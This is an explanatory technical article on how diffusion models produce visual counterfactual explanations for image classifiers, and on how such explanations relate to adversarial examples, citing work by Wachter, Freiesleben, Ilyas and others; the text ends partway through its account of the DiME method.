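# Diffusion-model counterfactual explanations for image classifiers and their closeness to adversarial examples

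## What is a visual counterfactual, and what does a diffusion model contribute to it?

A visual counterfactual is an edited image that shows what would have to change in a picture for an image classifier to give a different answer. It is a tool of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of neural networks understandable to people. The method tests whether changing the input changes the output, which doesn't require an explanation of the network's inner workings. Since 2022, researchers have made these edits with diffusion models, the kind of generative model behind many text-to-image systems.

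Suppose a classifier labels a portrait of a woman with a neutral expression "not smiling". A good edit shows the same woman in the same pose and light, with the corners of her mouth raised and perhaps some teeth showing, and the classifier labels the edited picture "smiling". *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) studies this case using DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network, as the classifier and pictures from CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face images with 40 yes-or-no labels each.

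The more common kind of visual explanation is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its importance for the answer. On this portrait, the heatmap would probably highlight the mouth. The viewer would then know where the evidence is, but would have to guess whether it is the curve of the lips, the teeth or the shadow under the lower lip. The edit shows the change itself, and it can also reveal other features that may affect the answer. If it narrows the woman's eyes or adds lipstick, for example, the classifier may be using those features too, or the editing tool may just tend to make such changes.

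Here, the explained classifier is the classifier whose decision is to be explained, and the target class is the class the edit should make it predict.

### The objective and its three demands

The idea came to images from credit decisions and data-protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a person whom a bank refuses a loan should learn, for example, that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured it. The applicant can act on that or contest it, and the bank need not disclose how its model works. To find such statements automatically, they held the model's weights fixed and searched over inputs:

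$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f(x')$ the model's output and $y'$ the target output. The first term is a classification loss, which shrinks as $f(x')$ nears $y'$. The second is a distance, which grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. The weight $\lambda$ multiplies the classification loss, and Wachter and colleagues raised it step by step until $f(x')$ was close enough to $y'$. For any fixed $\lambda$, dividing both terms by $\lambda$ gives an equivalent form in which the distance has weight $1/\lambda$ and the classification loss has none.

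The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Wachter and colleagues tested the objective on law-school records, looking for changes that would have given each student an average predicted grade. They began with the squared Euclidean distance. One solution gave a student a race of 0.3, although that column holds only 0 and 1. After they restricted race to those two values, another solution included a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum at American colleges. Scaling each column by its spread brought the grades back into range. For general use, they recommended the sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation, because this distance tends to leave most features unchanged.

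With three columns a researcher can spot nonsense and repair it by hand. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152, and its realism depends on how they combine; every single pixel can lie in its legal range while the whole is static. Research on images has therefore made realism a demand of its own. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, name three:

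- validity: the explained classifier assigns the edited image to the target class with high probability;
- realism: the edited image looks as much as possible like a natural image;
- closeness: the edit makes only the smallest semantic change that the new class requires.

A semantic change is one that a person can see and name. For example, adding black and white stripes to a horse would lead a viewer to call it a zebra.

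These demands can conflict. The untouched portrait is perfectly close and realistic, but it is invalid. A photograph of another woman smiling is valid and realistic, but it explains nothing about this portrait. Augustin and colleagues make a similar criticism of some earlier generators, whose outputs looked convincing but had almost nothing in common with the starting image. Making the classifier more confident in "smiling" usually requires a broader grin, which changes the original more. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add diversity, the ability to offer several different edits for one image, and observe that methods often neglect it.

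### Why the search ends in noise

Validity and closeness without realism give an adversarial example: an input altered so that a classifier errs although the correct label, as a person would give it, has not changed. The standard way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, typically all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, and search inside it for the perturbation that raises the classifier's loss $L$ the most:

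$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\bigl(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\bigr)$$

Each round computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. When $y$ is the correct label, this drives the classifier away from it. To reach a particular target class, an attacker instead lowers the loss for that class. The search is dependable. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses for each image were close together.

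Finding an adversarial example is very nearly the same problem as minimizing Wachter's objective, as Wachter and colleagues noted. For an ordinary classifier that works on pixels, the solutions are nearly the same too. A real smile shifts the lips, cheeks and shadows, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and makes $d$ large. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture also flips the classifier's answer, at a tiny fraction of the distance. A search that returns the pattern is therefore working correctly, because the pattern is the better solution under the objective as written.

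*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the best-known account of why a faint pattern can be enough to change a classifier's output, starting from the linear case. In a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ shifts the output by $w^\top\eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the shift equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. In a small numerical example from the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), moving each input up or down by 0.5 raises the probability of a class from 12 to 82 per cent, an increase of about 3.5 in the log-odds.

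Deep networks are not linear, and the survey lists this account as one of three, with no consensus among researchers. Wachter and colleagues informally suggested instead that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, usually called the data manifold, which is a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. On either account, the result is useless to a viewer. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) explain in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that people see such perturbations as noise, which they can't understand or act on.

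### Realism before diffusion models

Several groups had tried to steer the search back towards real images. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists gradient-based methods, methods that permit only certain manipulations, and methods that use a generative model to keep the edit near the manifold of real images. Some of the generative methods used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Others used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real photographs. If the search runs over the generator's code instead of pixels, the edit can contain only what the generator can produce.

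This worked on narrow collections such as faces or bird species. Augustin and colleagues found no demonstration that the leading GAN method, which uses StyleGAN2, scaled to ImageNet, the standard photograph collection with hundreds of classes. The method also needs a new StyleGAN for every classifier. They also objected to a method that relies on a class-conditional GAN, because the generator adds its own class information, which should ideally come only from the classifier being explained.

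The other route kept the plain gradient search and changed the classifier. A robust classifier is trained to keep its prediction under small worst-case perturbations, for instance by including PGD attacks among the training images. The faint pattern no longer flips the prediction, so the search has to make visible changes, and these often look like features of the target class. But the resulting edits explain only the robust classifier and tell someone who uses an ordinary one little about it. Robust classifiers are also markedly less accurate. In the comparison by Väth and colleagues, the robust network reaches 57.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.8 per cent for the ordinary ConvNeXt.

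### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images step by step. The version on which most later work builds comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Its forward process involves no learning. Starting from a clean image $x_0$, each of $T$ steps shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. Because sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, the result after any number of steps has a closed formula:

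$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s),\quad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Ho and colleagues used $T=1000$ steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the mixture at the halfway point is the original multiplied by about 0.28 plus the noise multiplied by 0.96. By the last step, the original's factor is below 0.01.

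The learning lies in the reverse direction. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ receives a noisy image and the step number, and training minimises the squared error between its output and the noise that went into the mixture. With the trained network, one reverse step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

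where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma_t$. The step subtracts a small portion of the predicted noise and adds a little new randomness. Repeated from pure noise down to $t=0$, it produces a new image.

Solving the forward formula for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives the denoised estimate:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

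$\hat x_0$ is the model's single-step estimate of the clean image beneath the noise in $x_t$. At high noise, many clean images are compatible with $x_t$, and squared-error training makes the estimate something like their average, so it is smooth and lacks detail. The estimate is useful for counterfactuals because an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, and $\hat x_0$ is close to one at every stage of the denoising.

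The noise prediction also approximates a scaled gradient of log-probability, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\approx-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, where $p$ is the distribution of noisy images. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the image towards higher probability, and so towards images like those in the training set. Wachter's objective has no term that does this. The diffusion model adds the missing preference for realistic images through its learned prior, which is what it has learned about which images and combinations of features are likely.

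### Steering towards a class

Left alone, the reverse process produces any plausible image. Classifier guidance steers it by adding a classifier's gradient to each denoising step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, derive it from Bayes' rule: to sample images of class $y$, multiply the probability of each reverse step by the probability $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ that a classifier gives to $y$. Sampling from that product exactly is intractable. If the classifier's log-probability is close to linear over the short range of one step, however, the product is again a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and only its mean $\mu$ moves:

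$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\bigr)$$

The scale $s$ sets how strongly the classifier guides sampling. A larger $s$ gives images that fit the class better and vary less. In a toy example with three Gaussian classes, Ho and Salimans show that samples move away from the other classes and concentrate in smaller regions as guidance increases. This effect may explain why an edited smile sometimes looks exaggerated.

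The gradient in this formula is the one that a targeted PGD attack follows, apart from the scaling and the sign function. Ho and Salimans remark that guided sampling can look like an attempt to confuse the classifier with a gradient-based attack. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, but their classifier had been trained on noisy images for this purpose, and the classifiers that people want explained usually have not. When Augustin and colleagues steered the process with an ordinary classifier through the denoised estimate, they again got a tiny change without visible meaning, so alternating between pushing and denoising does not guarantee a semantic change by itself.

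To edit an image instead of generating a new one, the methods add noise to the original up to an intermediate step, the noise level, and run the guided reverse process from there. The noise removes fine detail but leaves the coarse layout, so the noise level limits how much can change. DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) starts at step 60 of 200, and Augustin and colleagues start at step 100 of 200. Both include distance from the original in the guidance, so they use Wachter's two terms within a process that keeps pulling towards likely images. DiME also keeps Wachter's rising weight. If an edit fails to flip the answer with a classification weight of 8, the method tries again with 10 and then 15.

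Evaluations of such edits often report the flip rate and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The flip rate is the share of edited images that the explained classifier assigns to the target class. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, which compares two sets of images by extracting features from each with an Inception network, fitting a Gaussian to each set of features, and measuring the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID counts as more realistic.

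On the smile task, Jeanneret and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for DiME, against 66.9, 35.8 and 29.4 for three earlier generative methods, whose figures they took from a previous paper. A face-recognition network still matched 98.3 per cent of DiME's edited faces to the originals. Part of the FID gap may come from how little DiME alters, since a set of unedited images would score a perfect zero, but the gap is wide. They also chose diffusion models over GANs partly for practical reasons, because diffusion models train more stably and, at a similar FID, cover more of the variety in the data. A single diffusion model, trained without labels, can also be used with many classifiers of the same kind of image.

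Diffusion-based edits take a lot of computing time because each one needs many passes through a large network. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the existing diffusion methods as computationally demanding, slow and imprecise about where they edit. Its method concentrates the sampling on the regions that matter for the classifier's decision, and the paper reports that it runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline.

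### Compressed codes and the implicit classifier

Much of that computation goes into detail that no viewer perceives. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 GPU days, and that drawing 50,000 samples takes about five days on one A100 GPU. Their latent diffusion model works on an autoencoder's compressed code instead of on pixels. An encoder $\mathcal E$ turns the image into a code $z=\mathcal E(x)$, a grid with shorter sides than the image. If each side shrinks by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The noising and denoising run on $z$ by the same formulas as before, and a decoder $\mathcal D$ turns the final code back into pixels in a single pass. Cross-attention layers, which relate each position in the grid to the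 words of a prompt, let text direct the result. Latent diffusion makes it possible to produce counterfactuals for larger images and a far wider range of subjects. However, $\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x))$ only approximates $x$, so even an unedited image comes back slightly altered.

Latent models of this kind usually get their class or prompt signal from classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans devised to do without a separate classifier. They train one network both with and without the label $c$, by blanking the label at random during training. At sampling time they combine its two predictions:

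$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

The weight $w$ exaggerates whatever the label changes in the prediction. By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid z_t)$ is proportional to $p(z_t\mid c)/p(z_t)$, so a generative model that knows both densities already contains a classifier. If both noise predictions were exact, their difference would give its gradient:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(c\mid z_t)=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)\bigr]$$

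This is the implicit classifier. Ho and Salimans caution that real predictions come from an unconstrained network, so the difference between these predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier. In practice, it still steers sampling well enough.

For an explanation, the source of that signal matters more than its mathematical justification. An edit guided only by the implicit classifier shows what the diffusion model has learned about "smiling". The classifier being explained has no influence on the edit unless its own gradient is also used. Augustin and colleagues therefore chose a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that every class feature in the edit would have to come from the classifier they wanted to explain.

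## Are counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples the same thing?

When an edit takes all its class features from the classifier being explained, it follows the same gradients an attacker would use. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this when they called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". If that is literally true, a diffusion model can only make attacks look better. Later authors accept that the mathematics is shared but disagree about whether the two differ in other ways.

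### One optimisation problem, two reputations

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, because both are defined as the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. Yet researchers offer counterfactual explanations to loan applicants as explanations that anyone can follow, while adversarial examples are notorious for making no sense. Browne and Swift call this difference the explanatory divide and look for its cause outside the mathematics.

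Wachter and colleagues suggested two causes for the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. One was the choice of distance measure, since attacks usually spread a small change over many inputs, while a good explanation changes few. Browne and Swift counter with the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, who showed that changing a single pixel is enough, in most cases, to make a network misclassify an image as at least one other class. This change is sparse and visible, but it does not explain the network's decision.

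The other suggested cause was that adversarial images lie off the data manifold and so do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reply that such images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. This reply is weaker because it shows only that the images can exist. Wachter's point still holds if "possible" means "likely to turn up", and Browne and Swift grant that such patterns would probably not arise by chance.

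They themselves distinguish the two by semantics, that is, by whether the altered quantities are meaningful to a person. Income and the redness of one pixel are both numbers in a vector, but only income is meaningful. A meaningful quantity need not be a good reason for the decision. For example, a counterfactual that flips a hiring decision by changing the applicant's race explains the decision and also shows that it was made for a bad reason.

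Browne and Swift conclude that researchers must find meaning in the hidden layers of image classifiers. In their hypothetical explanation, an image would have been classified as a "car" instead of a "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. They admit that units with such clear meanings seem to be the exception, and mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Diffusion-based edits don't require anyone to interpret a hidden unit, because they change thousands of pixels together in combinations that a viewer can name.

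### A classifier with a spare dimension

For example, suppose all data lie on the line $x_2=0$, and the class is the sign of $x_1$. The classifier computes $f=x_1+10x_2$ and predicts "positive" when $f>0$. The second term is zero at every data point, so the classifier labels them all correctly, and the data provide no evidence that the weight of 10 is wrong.

Take the input $(-2,0)$, where $f=-2$. The shortest way to the decision boundary runs along the weight vector $w=(1,10)$:

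$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w=\frac{2}{101}(1,10)\approx(0.02,\,0.20)$$

The short step has length about 0.2. The shortest flip that stays on the data line is $(2,0)$, which is about ten times as long. Both steps end exactly on the boundary, so the classifier's answer changes with any further movement in the same direction. The short step is a miniature adversarial example because $x_1$ has barely moved and is still clearly negative, whereas the long step ends where the positive data begin.

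The short step shows that the classifier is ten times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$, which an engineer needs to know to protect it from tampered inputs. The long step shows that, among inputs that actually occur, the classification changes when $x_1$ passes zero. A person who wants to understand why this input was classed differently from the positive examples in the data needs the long step, because they all have the same $x_2$.

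An edit confined to the data also can't distinguish the fragile classifier from a sound one. A sound classifier that computed $f=x_1$ and ignored $x_2$ would have exactly the same flip along the data, and $(2,0)$ would also be its shortest flip overall.

We can't choose between the steps on semantics alone. Suppose $x_2$ is a box on a loan form that every applicant leaves blank. The statement "You would have got the loan if that box had contained 0.2" is easy to understand and exposes a fault in the system, but an applicant can't learn from it how the people who got loans differ from those who didn't.

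Wachter's preferred distance does settle the choice, at least here. Because $x_2$ never varies in the data, the scaling makes any change to it infinitely large, and the search returns $(2,0)$. This works only because the data run parallel to an axis. If the data and the decision boundary are rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates vary equally, and the smallest change that flips the classification under the scaled distance leaves the data line again. Images resemble the rotated case, because every pixel varies a great deal and realism depends on how pixel values combine. A suitable distance would have to account for the shape of the data, which a diffusion model's learned prior roughly supplies.

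### True labels and maximal closeness

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, denies that the two are the same kind of object. He imagines a perfect classifier, which is right about every image that has a correct label. One can still ask what would change its answer for a handwritten 3, and get a similar-looking 9. But nobody can fool this classifier, so it has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples. His definitions differ accordingly:

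- a counterfactual to $x$ is an input at the smallest possible distance $d$ from $x$ that receives a different answer from $f$;
- an adversarial is any input within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that receives a different answer, provided that this answer is wrong.

The main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Freiesleben also explains why searching for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently mostly turns up misclassified images. Because the data manifold is so small and images of different classes lie far apart, the nearest such image is probably of a kind the classifier was not trained on.

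The lesser difference is how close the altered input must be to the original. An attacker can accept any input within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and may even prefer a more distant one, because attacks that go further past the decision boundary transfer better to other models. In an explanation, however, unnecessary changes can be misleading. Freiesleben describes two altered loan applications that the model would accept. They are identical except that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender. Gender has no effect on the decision, but an applicant who saw only that version would think it did.

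These definitions give an awkward result in the linear example. The short step is the counterfactual because it leads to the nearest input that flips the classifier's output, and the long step is not a counterfactual under ordinary distance. By the same reasoning, the faint noise pattern gives the counterfactual of the portrait with the neutral expression, and the visible smile is only an alternative. The short step is also an adversarial example if the class is still the sign of $x_1$ away from the data line, but not if correct labels exist only on the line, because Freiesleben applies the term only to inputs with a true label.

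Freiesleben's framework offers two ways to avoid this result. A different distance measure might make the smile the nearest change that flips the classification, although he leaves open whether the right measure would produce fewer adversarial examples. He also requires a counterfactual *explanation* to present the counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, which the noise pattern does not do. This requirement is close to Browne and Swift's criterion, and Freiesleben agrees with them that the difference is semantic, but he rejects their view that it depends on whether the inputs have names. Attackers also target tables, where they alter named fields that experts consider irrelevant, and researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images without naming any hidden unit. Both observations count against Browne and Swift's view, and each diffusion-based method adds evidence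 for the second.

### When two algorithms return the same point

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can differ by definition even if the algorithms for finding them produce the same output. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compare Wachter's counterfactual method with two standard adversarial attacks, Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) and DeepFool.

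Their analysis assumes that the classifier's score is linear near the input, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, that distance is Euclidean, and that every feature may change. Let $s$ be the target score and $m=s-f(x)$ the gap to be closed. With a weight $\lambda$ on the distance term, Wachter's method changes the input by

$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}}=m\,(ww^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}w=\frac{m}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

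The C&W attack puts a weight $c$ on its classification loss, which gives the step $\delta_{\text{C\&W}}=c\,w$. This step and Wachter's both point along $w$ and differ only in length. They coincide when $c=m/\lVert w\rVert^2$ and $\lambda$ goes to zero, which corresponds to Wachter's weight on the classification loss growing without limit. DeepFool moves straight to the boundary of the linear approximation, so it reaches the same point when the target score is $s=0$. In the linear example, all three methods return $(0.02, 0.20)$.

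For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between the two solutions, measured in any $p$-norm:

$$\lVert x_{\text{Wachter}}-x_{\text{C\&W}}\rVert_p\le\left\lVert\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)(s-f(x))-cI\right\rVert_p\lVert w\rVert_p$$

They conclude that the two outputs are more alike for inputs near the decision boundary, where $f(x)$ is close to $s$. But the bound can be very loose. In the linear example with $\lambda=1$ and $c=2/101$, it allows a Euclidean distance of about 20, while the actual distance is about 0.002. The matrix norm also counts directions perpendicular to $w$, along which neither method moves the input. Their contribution grows like $m/\lambda$, so the bound goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero, even though the two solutions converge. The explicit formulas for the two steps are better evidence of equivalence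 than the bound.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the bounds on three tables of personal data: Adult (48,842 people, predicting income above $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting release on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They found no violations with either logistic regression or small neural networks. For logistic regression, this was nearly guaranteed because its score is linear.

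Their rank correlations are more informative, because they measure how far two methods agree on which features to change most, with 1 meaning the same ranking. On Adult and COMPAS, the average correlation between Wachter's method and the two gradient attacks was between 0.88 and 0.97. They also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search an autoencoder's latent space to stay near real data, and the averages were between 0.90 and 1.00. When one method searched the inputs directly and the other searched the latent space, the averages fell to between 0.57 and 0.86. The correlations depended more on how the methods searched than on whether they were designed to explain or to attack. Staying near real data evidently isn't enough to make a method explanatory, since realistic attacks can use the same search.

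All of this evidence comes from tabular data and points drawn from two-dimensional Gaussians. A linear approximation may hold for a faint perturbation, but it is much less plausible for a change as large as turning a neutral face into a smiling one. The equivalence is therefore best supported for small changes to the input, while diffusion-based edits usually make large ones.

### If the noise carries information

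So far the short flip has looked like a defect of the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often reflects real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function $g$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta$:

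$$\mathbb E[\,y\,g(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,g(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a visible ear over an invisible texture that predicts the class equally well.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images in the new training set look mislabelled. They trained new classifiers on this set and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When the target classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3 per cent, compared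 with 95.3 per cent after normal training. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would mislabel the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

The linear example shows why the harder version matters. In that example, $x_2$ is always zero and predicts nothing, but $f$ as a whole counts as a useful non-robust feature because it equals $x_1$ on the data and a tiny step reverses its sign. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits such mixtures of a useful feature and a useless one, but reply that classifiers trained on them would not generalise. Suppose all the data sit at $x_1=-2$ or $x_1=2$, and we push each point just across the boundary, give it the opposite label, and train a linear classifier on the result, starting from zero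 weights. The classifier learns mainly that a negative $x_1$ means "positive", and misclassifies every original point. The CIFAR-10 classifiers did far better, so their perturbations must have carried some information that also holds for real photographs.

We can add such information to the example by setting $x_2$ to $0.1$ for the positive class and $-0.1$ for the negative. $x_2$ now predicts the class perfectly, though a change of 0.2 reverses its prediction. At $(-2,-0.1)$ the score is $-3$, and $x_2$ supplies a third of it. The smallest change that flips the classification is about $(0.03, 0.30)$, which replaces genuine evidence for one class with evidence for the other. An explanation that mentioned only $x_1$ would be easier to read, but it would omit a third of the score.

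Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. They add that methods that impose a prior to make explanations readable hide features the classifier uses. Diffusion-based edits do this. The criticism is fair when an edit is presented as a complete explanation, but less so when it is presented as a single true fact about the classifier. If raising the corners of the mouth changes the classifier's answer, that remains true even if a faint texture would change it too.

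It is still unclear how much of the noise is informative. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran built adversarial examples that exploit no useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The short step in the original linear example is also a bug in this sense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features themselves are useful, arguing that really useful features should be enough to learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, making the noise larger and more coherent might make some of it readable, though this would not work for bugs, which contain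 no such parts.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an edit adds a hat to the woman in the portrait without changing her mouth, and the classifier now labels her "smiling". Browne and Swift's criterion makes this edit an explanation because a person can name the hat, even though it is irrelevant to whether she is smiling. Freiesleben's criterion makes it an adversarial example, provided the edit is within $\varepsilon$, because the new label is wrong. If no smaller edit changes the label, it is also a counterfactual in his sense, so the two categories overlap.

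The published version of his article, Freiesleben (2021), has a similar case from banking. A lending model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans, and an applicant gets her loan by declaring two pets she doesn't have. The bank considers this fraud, but for the engineer who maintains the model, the same altered form is an excellent explanation because it exposes a correlation the model should not rely on.

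The hat could also be irrelevant to the classifier, if the edit also raised the corners of the mouth and that alone changed the answer. The hat could then mislead the viewer, like the gender change in the loan example. Naming the hat wouldn't prevent this, and neither would checking the true label, which is now "smiling" with or without the hat. Requiring the edited image to be as close as possible to the original would rule out the hat, but under a pixel distance it would also rule out the smile, in favour of noise. To find out whether the answer still changes without the hat, the viewer has to query the classifier again.

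In the opposite case, the edit makes the woman smile, so the classifier's new label is correct. By Freiesleben's criterion this cannot be an attack, but it may still explain very little. An artist who had never seen the classifier could paint the same smile, and any competent smile detector would change its label. The edit confirms that the classifier's label for this picture matches the one people would give, but it doesn't show which part of the smile the classifier responds to.

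An edit can contain an adversarial attack even when its new label is correct. Suppose a classifier requires a broad grin, and an edit adds a slight but visible smile along with a pattern too faint to see. The smile makes the new label correct, but the classifier changes its answer only because of the pattern. A stricter version of the linear classifier, $f=x_1-1+10x_2$, shows the same effect. Moving from $(-2,0)$ to $(0.5,0.1)$ makes the true class positive and raises the score to $0.5$. Without the small change in $x_2$, which plays the role of the pattern, the score would be $-0.5$ and the answer would stay negative.

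## How can an ordinary classifier steer a diffusion model?

Classifier guidance needs the classifier's gradient at every denoising step, and the image is noisy until the last step. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier can handle noisy images because it was trained on them, but the classifier being explained usually can't. A copy retrained on noisy images would be a different classifier and might base its predictions on different features. Such training is often impractical even for plain image generation. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) cites the cost of training, the lack of data in fields such as medicine, and the very small number of published noise-trained classifiers.

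Taking the gradient of an ordinary classifier directly on the noisy images doesn't work either. When Jeanneret and colleagues tried this on a small validation set of faces, the flip rate was 19.7 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for adding and removing noise without guidance. The flip rate rose to 97.9 per cent when the same classifier received clean images during guidance. The diffusion model therefore has to supply a clean image at each step, and the main methods differ in how much computation they use to produce it.

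### DiME: denoising to the end at every step

DiME works its way down from a noisy version of the original $x$ at step 60 of 200. At each step $t$ it does three things:

1. It runs the diffusion model without guidance from the noisy image $x_t$ all the way to the end, which gives a clean image $\tilde x_t$. (At the very first step, the original itself serves as the clean image.)
2. It gives $\tilde x_t$ to the explained classifier and computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels of $\tilde x_t$.
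3. It rescales this gradient and uses it to shift the reverse step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$.

The loss has a classification term and a closeness term:

$$\tilde L(\tilde x_t)=\lambda_c\,L_{\text{class}}(\tilde x_t;y)+\lambda_p\,L_{\text{perc}}(\tilde x_t,x)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target class $y$. $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares the features that a standard network, VGG19, extracts from the two images, so it penalises a changed face more than a slight shift in brightness. Jeanneret and colleagues set $\lambda_p=30$, start with $\lambda_c=8$, and add a penalty on the pixel difference between $x_t$ and $x$ with a weight of 0.05.

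The difficulty is in the third step. The loss depends on $\tilde x_t$, but the guidance formula needs a gradient with respect to $x_t$. The chain rule would require backpropagation through as many as 60 passes of the diffusion model, with all their intermediate results held in memory. Jeanneret and colleagues avoid this by going back to the forward formula, $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\tilde x_t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. If we solve it for $\tilde x_t$ and treat the noise as fixed, the derivative is a single number:

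$$\nabla_{x_t}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\tilde x_t}\tilde L$$

The rescaling changes only the gradient's length, so DiME pushes in the same direction as an attacker with the same loss would push the clean image. Any protection against adversarial patterns must therefore come from the denoising before and after each push.

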